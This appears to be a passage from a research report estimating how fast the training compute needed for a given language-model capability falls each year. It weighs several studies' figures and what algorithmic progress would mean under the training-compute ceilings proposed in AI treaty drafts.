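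The next step was to calculate b for each model by subtracting k × ln F from its score. For models that were the most capable at their release, and leaving out those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. To turn this into a saving of compute, compare an old and a new model with the same score. Setting the two versions of the formula equal gives:

F(old) / F(new) = exp((b(new) − b(old)) / k)

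For one year this is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

The range around that figure runs from 1× to 50×, mainly because k is uncertain. A smaller k means that compute explains less of the improvement, so better methods must explain more. Because k is also in the denominator of an exponent, small changes in it have large effects. The LLaMA 3.1 value of k gives a rate of about 20× a year, and the LLaMA 2 value gives about 4×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may not be true.

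Under a fixed compute limit, the rise in b is more useful than the sixfold figure because it shows how much scores improve when compute stays the same. It is also less sensitive to k. The central estimate is a rise of about 0.3 units (7 ECI points) a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units (about 2 to 12 points).

Other versions of the calculation give different rates:

- When they included distilled models and a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the rate was about 5×.
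- When they estimated k from all models at once, it was 2.7× to 3.5×. This version probably understates progress, since it credits some of the benefit of better methods to compute.
- A simple regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20×, with an interval from 7× to 40×.

### Progress at a fixed budget

Ho and colleagues also made a direct check that does not use k. They grouped models that were among the most capable when they came out with later models trained on similar compute, with each group covering a twofold range. They then fitted a line through each group's best scores over time. The table puts their 19 groups into five ranges and converts the gains into approximate ECI points.

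| Centre of the groups (FLOP) | Models in each group | Gain per year (units) | Gain per year (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.8 × 10^23 | 6 to 7 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 9 to 37 |
| 3.5 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^24 | 4 to 7 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2 to 7 |
| 2.8 to 8.9 × 10^24 | 6 to 10 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 9 to 18 |
| 1.8 to 2.8 × 10^25 | 5 to 9 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 5 to 9 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 × 10^26 | 3 | 1.2 | 28 |

The median gain is about 0.4 units a year, somewhat above the 0.3 from the formula. The individual results are too noisy to show whether progress is faster at one level than another. Even though neighbouring groups overlap, the estimate near 10^23 drops from 1.6 to 0.4 when the group's centre moves from 1.1 to 1.8 × 10^23. The results around 10^24 are steadier, at 0.3 in most groups.

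These gains include some catch-up progress even though the budget is fixed. A developer training a model at 10^24 in 2025 could use text written by models trained with a hundred times as much compute. The groups near 4 × 10^26 come closest to showing frontier progress, since hardly anyone had trained a larger model. But each group has only three models, all released while developers were adopting reasoning training.

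Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI used GPT models of different sizes to estimate how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to reach the newer model's score. The result implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. The comparison is useful for studying a compute ceiling because both models were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, although OpenAI may have used larger models to help train gpt-oss-20b.

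### Scher's estimate of catch-up progress

Scher measured catch-up progress directly. He used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, leaving out the speculative ones and correcting a few he thought were wrong. He measured capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each threshold score (5, 10, 15 and so on), he took the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then fitted a line through these models, and its slope gave the yearly fall in compute at that score.

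The required compute fell more than tenfold a year at nine of the twelve thresholds with enough data, and the median fall was 16× a year. Scher's weighted average was 57×. At 16× a year the required compute halves about every three months, and at 57× about every two. His best guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

Scher chose the weights himself, giving less to the lowest thresholds because the data include few early, weak models, and none to scores of 50 and above because only a few months of data existed there. The weighted average depends heavily on the threshold at 45, which produced a rate of about 30,000× a year. Leaving out that threshold alone reduces the average from 57× to about 25×. The median is the better summary of his data because a single extreme rate does not distort it in this way.

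As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × parameters × tokens and adding 10 per cent for post-training gives 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The same method gives 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP for Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, which is slightly more than Epoch AI's figure. The newer model did better on the benchmarks with about an eleventh of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 46-fold in a year.

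Scher had good reasons for picking this pair. Qwen2.5-72B was the best open model at its release, slightly better than Llama 3.1-405B, which took far more compute. It was therefore not an unusually inefficient starting point. Alibaba also published enough detail to calculate both figures. However, Scher chose the pair expecting a large difference in compute, so it is a favourable example rather than a typical one.

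### Objections and replies

Several readers thought Scher's figure of 60× was too high. One argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were responsible for most of the result. Their developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a large improvement. When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The falls at the thresholds of 30, 35 and 40, which neither model affects, were also 16× to 26× a year. The critic accepted that the two models were not responsible for most of the result, but thought the drop to 44× was still large for removing only two models, and preferred the median.

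The threshold at 45 shows how such distortions arise. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass that score. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed it with much less compute, so the trend line counts the difference as a week of progress. Even without Grok 3, the rate at this threshold is about 3,300× a year, so one outlier does not explain it. Similarly, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with, by Ho and colleagues' estimates, around a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million×.

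Missing models can also make the line too steep. Scher's data have no compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and probably with less compute. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had already passed 5. The method also uses the lowest compute estimate at every score, so one estimate that is much too low can set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave rates of about 200× because Epoch AI's database had wrong values for two models.

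Another objection is that later models may score higher partly because their developers have had more time to tune them for the tests in the index, and because the test questions are more likely to have leaked into their training data. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. Ho and colleagues tested for this kind of effect by scoring models separately on benchmarks that leading developers report and on benchmarks they do not. Scores were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, or about 3 ECI points, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. This suggests that tuning for reported benchmarks is not the main explanation for later models' higher scores, though the test cannot show whether all the benchmarks overstate practical ability.

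Reasoning models are harder to account for, because they may need less training compute for the same score but more computation for every answer. The critic argued that training compute is no longer a good measure of the cost of a capability. Scher replied that the cost of completing a task is usually small. He cited research in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which many attackers could afford. The critic agreed that costs hardly matter for a task that would be catastrophic if anyone could do it, but thought they matter for the tasks that make today's models commercially useful.

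The Qwen comparison gives some idea of the size of this effect. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, while Qwen2.5-72B wrote 8.5 million. At typical prices, the newer model cost about $38 to test and the older one $3.40, but the newer model needed only about a third of the operations because it has 22 times fewer active parameters and wrote only seven times as many tokens. Scher also compared the two models before post-training, without reasoning, and found them very close in capability. For this pair, most of the saving in training compute therefore came from sources other than longer answers.

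Developers could still gain from reasoning training under a fixed limit on training compute, but the recent pace of those gains may not continue, because the tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning training was partly a one-time gain. If pre-training methods improved 3× a year for two years and developers added a single tenfold gain in that time, the total would be 90×, or about 9.5× a year. A measured rate near 10× could fall back towards 3× once developers had finished adopting reasoning training.

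### Why the estimates differ

Ho and colleagues had tried a method much like Scher's, grouping models into narrow bands of capability and tracking the lowest compute used in each. The yearly falls ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. They put the result in an appendix because they thought it unreliable. Scher was unconvinced, since Ho and colleagues' preferred method takes its value of k from only twelve models.

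He also disagreed with their decision to leave out distilled models, because developers normally do use existing models to train new ones and he thought a measure of catch-up progress should include the practice. Including it is reasonable for predicting how soon models trained with less compute will match today's best, but less suitable for predicting progress under a compute ceiling once developers have gained all they can from distilling existing models. The lower estimates from Ho and colleagues suit that second prediction better. They are still not pure measures of frontier progress, because companies often do not disclose which models they distilled, and some apparently independent frontier models may have been trained on the outputs of others.

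After reviewing these estimates, Anson Ho settled on about 10× a year for pre-training and post-training together, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. He stressed that this was a guess that might change from one day to the next. Scher's 20× and Ho's 10× are well within each other's intervals. The evidence is strong enough to show that the compute needed to match an existing model falls more than slightly each year, but not to choose between these two figures.

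### Two forecasts for September 2026

Alongside his estimate, Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least training compute used for any model scoring 65 on the Artificial Analysis index would be around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80 per cent interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. His central figure is a twentieth of the 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025 and scored 65.9.

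He offered to bet on it. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, instead gave his own forecast of about 3 × 10^23, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. That would be a fall of about 13×, so the two disagreed less than it had seemed from their argument. Shah added that he expected this measure to overstate what he would call catch-up progress.

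The forecasts cannot be settled as stated, because Artificial Analysis changed the index. Both forecasters used version 3.0, the current version from September to December 2025. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 4.0 dropped three of the ten benchmarks in January 2026: MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025. By the end of September 2026 only three of the original ten remained, one of them revised. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the best models scored 73 on the old version and 50 or below on version 4.0, so a score of 65 on the newer index would have been a much harder target than either forecaster had in mind. Someone could still settle the question by running the ten old benchmarks on recent models with low training compute.

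Qwen 3.5 Flash is an obvious candidate for that test because it is within two ECI points of DeepSeek-V3.2. If it would have scored 65 on the old index, the answer to the forecast question is probably at most its estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That figure is inside both intervals but above both central predictions.

Small models released later in the year are not necessarily better candidates. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about new models, noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the version of the index then in use, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. But if all 27 billion of Qwen's parameters are active, a budget of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would allow only about 1.9 trillion training tokens, roughly a seventh of what Google seems to have used for Gemma 3, a model of the same size.

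## Whether efficiency gains are smaller for smaller training runs

Most of the yearly rates above assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Some methods save a larger proportion as runs grow. If those methods produced most of the past gains, the measured rates partly reflect the growth of training runs and would fall once a compute limit stopped that growth. Epoch AI now accepts that a handful of such methods may explain much of the progress it has measured.

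### Gains as a function of compute

Researchers measure a method's value by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor of training compute it saves at equal performance. If an old method needs 10^24 operations to reach some loss and a new one needs 5 × 10^23, the gain is 2×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. Training with the old method and C operations then gives the same performance as training with the new method and C / f(C) operations.

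How f changes with C depends on the loss curves of the two methods. For each method, the loss roughly follows a power law:

L − L₀ = A × C^−α

If loss follows L = L₀ + A·C^(−α), then C is training compute, L₀ is the loss that no amount of training removes, A is a constant, and α sets how steeply the loss falls. A method's efficiency gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. A method that only lowers A shifts the whole curve down and has the same gain at every scale. A method that raises α makes the curve steeper, and setting the old and new losses equal shows that its gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − α(old)/α(new)), where C is the old method's compute. The steeper curve can start above the old one, so such a method may do worse in small experiments and still do better in large ones.

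### What the small experiments found

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, trained a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the network design that nearly all assistants now use. They then ran ablations, replacing one component at a time with an older or alternative one and measuring how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most of the gains were small. The largest came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, the usual algorithm for adjusting the weights, cut it by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent. Rotary encoding, a newer way of encoding the position of each token, cut it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) cut it by a factor of 1.17. Changing the schedule for the size of the weight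 adjustments saved less than 5 per cent.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains from separate components did not multiply. When they put four old components back at once, the measured loss of efficiency was only 1.33×, compared with the 3.55× expected from multiplying the individual losses. They attribute the difference to old components performing worse in a modern network than in the networks they were designed for. Multiplying the gains that researchers report for separate methods therefore exaggerates progress. They also noticed that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains for it than later, independent papers do.

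They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, while a Transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. At a loss of 5.3, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains had given a prediction of 21.7 times less. At a stricter loss threshold, the Transformer needed 29 times less compute. Extending the curves to the compute used for Transformers in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

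The modern Transformer's lead grows with compute because its exponent is 0.093 and the LSTM's is 0.067. Ten times the compute cuts the Transformer's loss above the floor by about 19 per cent and the LSTM's by about 14 per cent. By the formula above, the Transformer's lead nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the refinements since then have mostly shifted the curve without making it steeper.

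This differs from the findings of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the usual estimate of 3× a year. That study estimated the Transformer's gain at 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×, and attributed about a fifth of nine years' progress to it.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The other large gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers split compute between the size of the network and the amount of training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger network, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022, finding that both should grow at about the same rate. Researchers call this rule "Chinchilla scaling", after the model Hoffmann's team trained to test it.

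Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training models. They assumed Hoffmann's loss formula was true and used it to work out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules are nearly equivalent at 10^20 FLOP, but the gain is 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The table applies the same formula to the three ceilings. The Chinchilla columns use the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

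| Training compute (FLOP) | Network and text under Kaplan's rule | Network and text under the Chinchilla rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 29 billion parameters, 580 billion tokens | about 7× |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 91 billion parameters, 1.8 trillion tokens | about 18× |
| 10^25 | 6.4 trillion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 290 billion parameters, 5.8 trillion tokens | about 46× |

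Kaplan's rule produces a network trained on less than one token per parameter, and the mismatch between model size and training data gets worse as compute increases. The mistake did little harm at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments, which helps explain why it took two years to correct.

### From small runs to a total

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied these gains to reconstruct the progress from 2012 to 2023. For 2023 they assumed a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule gives 352×, the Chinchilla correction 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. The first two changes depend on scale, and they account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated 22,000× for the same period. The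 first version of the reconstruction came to 6,930×, and their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML still gives that figure.

The total depends on a very long extrapolation. The scaling experiments used Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the largest runs used around 10^17 operations. The reconstruction extends their curves by five orders of magnitude, and reaching a 10^24 ceiling would mean extending them by seven. The fits are close within the range of the experiments, but small errors in the exponents become very large outside it. When Gundlach and colleagues held the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value and changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the gap without fixing the loss at any point in the measured range, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

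The exponents themselves are uncertain. Hoffmann's formula implies an exponent of about 0.154 for Transformers, compared with 0.093 here. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and divided it into tokens differently. Even so, the two Transformer estimates differ by more than the Transformer and LSTM estimates do, and the reconstruction combines gains calculated from both curves. Gundlach and colleagues also found little earlier work on training large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap between the two designs. Of the earlier studies they cite, one on speech found a steeper curve for Transformers, while one on translation found little difference between the designs.

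The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew within the measured range, and the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every version of the sensitivity test. However, the study covers only pre-training, stops in 2023, and includes no experiments on data. Its networks also read only 128 tokens at a time, so the experiments could not measure improvements that help with long documents.

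### Methods that help at any scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether models could keep improving if the supply of compute were frozen. They sorted methods into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mostly in large runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any size. From published results, they estimated gains of 20× to 50× for the Transformer and 7× to 11× for mixtures of experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods had smaller gains, such as 1.7× for rotary encoding. They concluded that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it.

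Some of these methods have been tested on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of 3.48× in the smaller model but only 1.80× in the larger one. Two compute-dependent methods, which reduce the computation needed to compare tokens, made the smaller model worse (0.67× and 0.52×) and the larger one only slightly worse (0.93× and 0.96×).

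The results only partly support the argument. The methods described as compute-independent do help small models, but if the gain halves when the model doubles in size, it does depend on compute. Neither compute-dependent method beat the baseline, so the expected benefit at larger scale is extrapolated from two data points. Each run also stopped after 50,000 steps, while full training of the larger model would take about 600,000, so some of the differences may reflect how fast the models learn early in training.

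Steven Byrnes, who warns that he is not an expert, based *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* largely on evidence from Gundlach and colleagues. He thinks the Transformer and the correct balance of parameters and tokens mattered a great deal, and that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 probably add up to an efficiency gain of less than 10×. He first guessed 3× to 5× and raised the figure after readers objected. His estimate excludes methods for handling long texts, which he thinks are very important but cannot quantify.

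An experiment with a different design had a similar result. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the published recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 on the public training text of each year, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 over the whole period, and better text reduced it by more. All the recipes were for Transformers, and Patel and Han chose the best balance of parameters and tokens for each, so neither of the two large changes could contribute to these savings. They warn that some recipe improvements may help more in larger runs, because their main purpose was to keep large runs stable.

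### What a ceiling would leave available

All three proposed ceilings are above the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their total. A developer limited to 10^23 FLOP would therefore have the Transformer's full advantage at that scale, and a developer limited to 10^25 would have a larger advantage. Today's developers already use Transformers and train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so neither change can produce further gains under a fixed ceiling.

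Gundlach and colleagues show that whether an efficiency gain appears to grow can depend on the baseline. They took ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers and assumed that each had a constant 2× advantage over a dense Transformer, one that uses all its weights for every token. The algorithms seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with dense Transformers. For a developer at a compute limit, the relevant baseline is the best method already in use.

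*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, considers what smaller efficiency gains for smaller training runs would mean for MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and colleagues had assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency improved 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 for models whose compute grew with the frontier, but only 155× for models held at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the 155× comes from the Transformer. Forethought concludes that a hard limit on training runs would work better than its supporters expect.

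That conclusion is plausible for the core algorithm but too strong as a forecast for assistants. Falcon-180B already had the two big scale-dependent changes, since it was a Transformer and its compute implies roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Those changes therefore explain none of DeepSeek-V3.2's 35-point lead over it at about the same compute. The lead must come from mixtures of experts, better text, post-training and learning from stronger models, which the experiments on small networks barely tested.

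A compute ceiling would exclude methods that help only above it. Suppose a new method steepens the loss curve as much as the Transformer did relative to the LSTM. If it starts saving compute above 10^24 FLOP, it would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.6 at 10^26 and about 7 at 10^27. If it already saved a factor of 2 at 10^24, it would save almost nothing at 10^23 and nearly 4× at 10^25. On this reasoning, a stricter ceiling moderately slows improvement as well as lowering the starting point. Each tenfold cut in compute would roughly halve the savings factor, even for a method as unusual as the Transformer.

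Some efficiency gains are larger for smaller training runs. Forethought cites a study that found filtering the training text helps small runs and hurts sufficiently large ones. Patel and Han suggest this is because a small network has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a very large one can learn from almost anything. If they are right, developers under a low compute limit would benefit more from careful filtering than developers at today's frontier do.

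### Evidence since 2023

Mixture of experts is the strongest recent candidate for an efficiency gain that depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant 2× gain, based on earlier studies, and left its scaling to future work. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the gain over a dense network rises as a power law in both compute and sparsity (how few of the experts each token uses). They predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP for a network that activates about 3 per cent of its experts.

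They then tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. The model with 0.85 billion active parameters, out of 17.5 billion in total, matched or slightly beat a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, the two runs took about 5 × 10^21 and 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. This is the most useful result for judging the proposed ceilings, because the larger run is within a factor of three of 10^23 and no long extrapolation is needed. However, the company was testing its own method, and it compared only one pair of models.

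*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) also found that the saving grows with model size and the number of experts. Earlier work found that the advantage fades in larger models, but it kept the amount of training text fixed. Mixtures of experts need more text to train their extra weights, and the advantage grows when they get it. The size of the gain is still disputed. Forethought cites another study that put it at 20× at only 10^20 FLOP. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), describes when adding experts mostly shifts the scaling curve instead of steepening it.

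The gain also depends on memory, because the inactive experts still have to be stored. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for a network that must fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes. The best number falls from 16 at 10^21 FLOP to 4 at 10^22, and at 10^23 a dense network is best. With the 640 gigabytes of eight H100 chips, 16 experts are still best at 10^24. These figures assume 16 bits per weight, and storing the weights at 4 bits leaves room for many more weights. Even so, a developer under a compute ceiling would gain less from experts if the assistant also had to fit on a personal computer.

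New optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights, seem to shift the scaling curve without steepening it. Gundlach and colleagues report that studies of Muon, a recent alternative to AdamW, found hardly any change in the scaling exponent, and their own comparison of AdamW with gradient descent gave the same result. Efficiency gains from new optimisers should therefore be about as large at 10^23 FLOP as at 10^25 FLOP.

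Low-precision training would help less than its popularity suggests. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 lets a chip perform more operations per second, but it does not reduce the number of operations. Under the European Commission's and the MIRI draft's counting rules, an 8-bit run therefore reaches the limit after the same number of operations as a 16-bit run. Only a rule that converted everything to 32-bit equivalents would allow the 8-bit run more operations, twice as many. Byrnes adds that such savings are limited because a number cannot take up less than one bit. Similarly, Sanderson and colleagues found that FlashAttention, a way of moving data around a chip more efficiently, cut training time for their larger model from 484 to 320 minutes but did not reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss.

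The largest gap in the evidence is how scale affects reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before the algorithm has anything to strengthen, and small models seem to stop improving sooner. It acknowledges that nobody has measured this cleanly. The scores of gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3.5 Flash suggest that if reinforcement learning needs a minimum scale, it is below 10^24 FLOP. But both models could learn from larger ones at the same company, so their scores don't show how well reinforcement learning works for a small model on its own.

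## Whether a ceiling would slow the search for better methods

A limit on the size of single training runs would allow most of the experiments that lead to new methods. In one study of 36 pre-training methods used in two leading open models, the published experiments behind each method took fewer than 10^24 operations. A ceiling could still slow the search if progress depends on research compute continuing to grow, or if the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only in large runs.

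### How researchers find a new method

Researchers usually test a proposed change first on a small network, training it with and without the change and comparing the losses. If the change helps, they repeat the comparison at several larger sizes and extrapolate the results to the size of the model they want to build. They then commit to the full run, which can occupy thousands of chips for months.

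Such extrapolation can be accurate. In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If a ceiling limited training to 10^24 operations, trials at a thousandth of that scale would take 10^21 operations each.

Most research compute goes to this exploration. In the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. Final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6 per cent of the $141 million spent by MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies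 never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments keep chips less busy.

A ceiling on each run would not affect most of this spending. If OpenAI paid $2 an hour for each H100-class chip and its experiments ran at a tenth of peak speed, the remaining $4.5 billion bought about 8 × 10^26 operations, enough for 800 runs of 10^24 operations each. Developers now test ideas on models much smaller than the final one, but under a ceiling the richest developers could afford hundreds of trials at full size.

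### What the published methods took to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pre-training methods. Barnett, who works at MIRI, took the methods from Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models that these two built on. For each method, he added up the compute used to train every model in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

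The totals range from almost nothing to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the figure for a technique that trains a model to predict several tokens at once. Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine produce mathematically identical results more efficiently, so their inventors did not need to train a whole model to check them.

Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under various compute limits. They could have developed about half under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. He concluded that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

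The ceilings in the treaty proposals are much looser than a limit at GPT-2's level (roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP). In Barnett's table, 29 of the 36 methods have totals below 10^23 FLOP, and all are below 10^24. These totals combine many training runs, whereas the proposed ceilings mostly apply to single runs. All the experiments together total about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

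Nearly all the methods the hardware limit would have excluded, those developed on more than eight H100s, are ways of dividing a training run among many chips. They shorten the run without reducing the number of operations, so they would matter little under a ceiling.

Barnett's estimates leave out most failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and the often far larger amounts of compute that later researchers use to confirm that a method works at scale. He also had no data on companies' secret methods or on post-training. These omissions could be large, since OpenAI's other research compute in 2024 was estimated at several hundred times what all 36 papers reported. Some of that compute went to things other than new methods, such as synthetic data. The reported compute may also be more than the methods required, because researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments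 and stopped the unpromising ones earlier.

Total compute per method also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that used negligible compute. If that continues, Barnett expects the median to reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A 10^24 FLOP limit on a whole research project would then exclude half of the new methods that need substantial compute, while the same limit on each run would exclude fewer.

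### Whether the costlier methods mattered more

Barnett counts every method equally, whether it saved 10 or 90 per cent of training compute. The table combines his figures with the savings described in earlier sections for five of the methods.

| Method | Compute in the experiments (FLOP) | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.67× |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 7.9× over the LSTM in small tests, more in larger runs |
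| Rotary encoding | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1.44× |
| Chinchilla scaling | 1.05 × 10^23 | 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more in larger runs |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 1.2 × 10^23 | from 2× to more than 7× |

Two of the three most valuable methods took a lot of compute to develop, so a strict limit would have slowed progress more than Barnett's count of methods suggests. Chinchilla scaling probably could not have been found with much less compute, because its advantage is barely visible in small runs. Researchers limited to GPT-2's compute might have missed it, but those under any of the three proposed ceilings would not have. The Transformer, which brought the largest gain, came from experiments on a single machine with eight chips already available in 2017.

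Josephson (2025), who with Sanderson and Foley sorted methods into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones, is more pessimistic about research with little compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, he attributes perhaps 99 per cent of all past gains to compute-dependent methods, which he says researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. One of his examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory when the network compares tokens. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, and its value became clear only as models grew.

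The Transformer's history counts against part of this argument, because the method brings larger savings in larger runs but still showed its advantage in small experiments that took 4 × 10^19 operations. Josephson's case is stronger for methods that look useless or harmful at small scale, since nobody would have a reason to try them at a larger scale.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though fewer laboratories could afford experiments at the frontier. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains. Most of these experiments would still fit under the proposed ceilings, since a hundred H100s running for a week at half their peak speed perform about 3 × 10^22 operations.

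The two also differ on export controls, which limit the chips a country can buy. Barnett thinks rival states already have enough hardware for algorithmic research, while Josephson expects the controls to delay the largest breakthroughs. Both arguments concern access to chips, which a ceiling on training runs would not reduce.

### If progress depends on growing compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume instead that compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress. They apply this assumption to the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

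Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the second, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on the compute available for experiments and on how good the algorithms already are, since ideas may get harder to find. After some time, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a constant multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. The growth of the time horizon is then:

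growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + m × growth of experimental compute)

Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and m is the constant multiple. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

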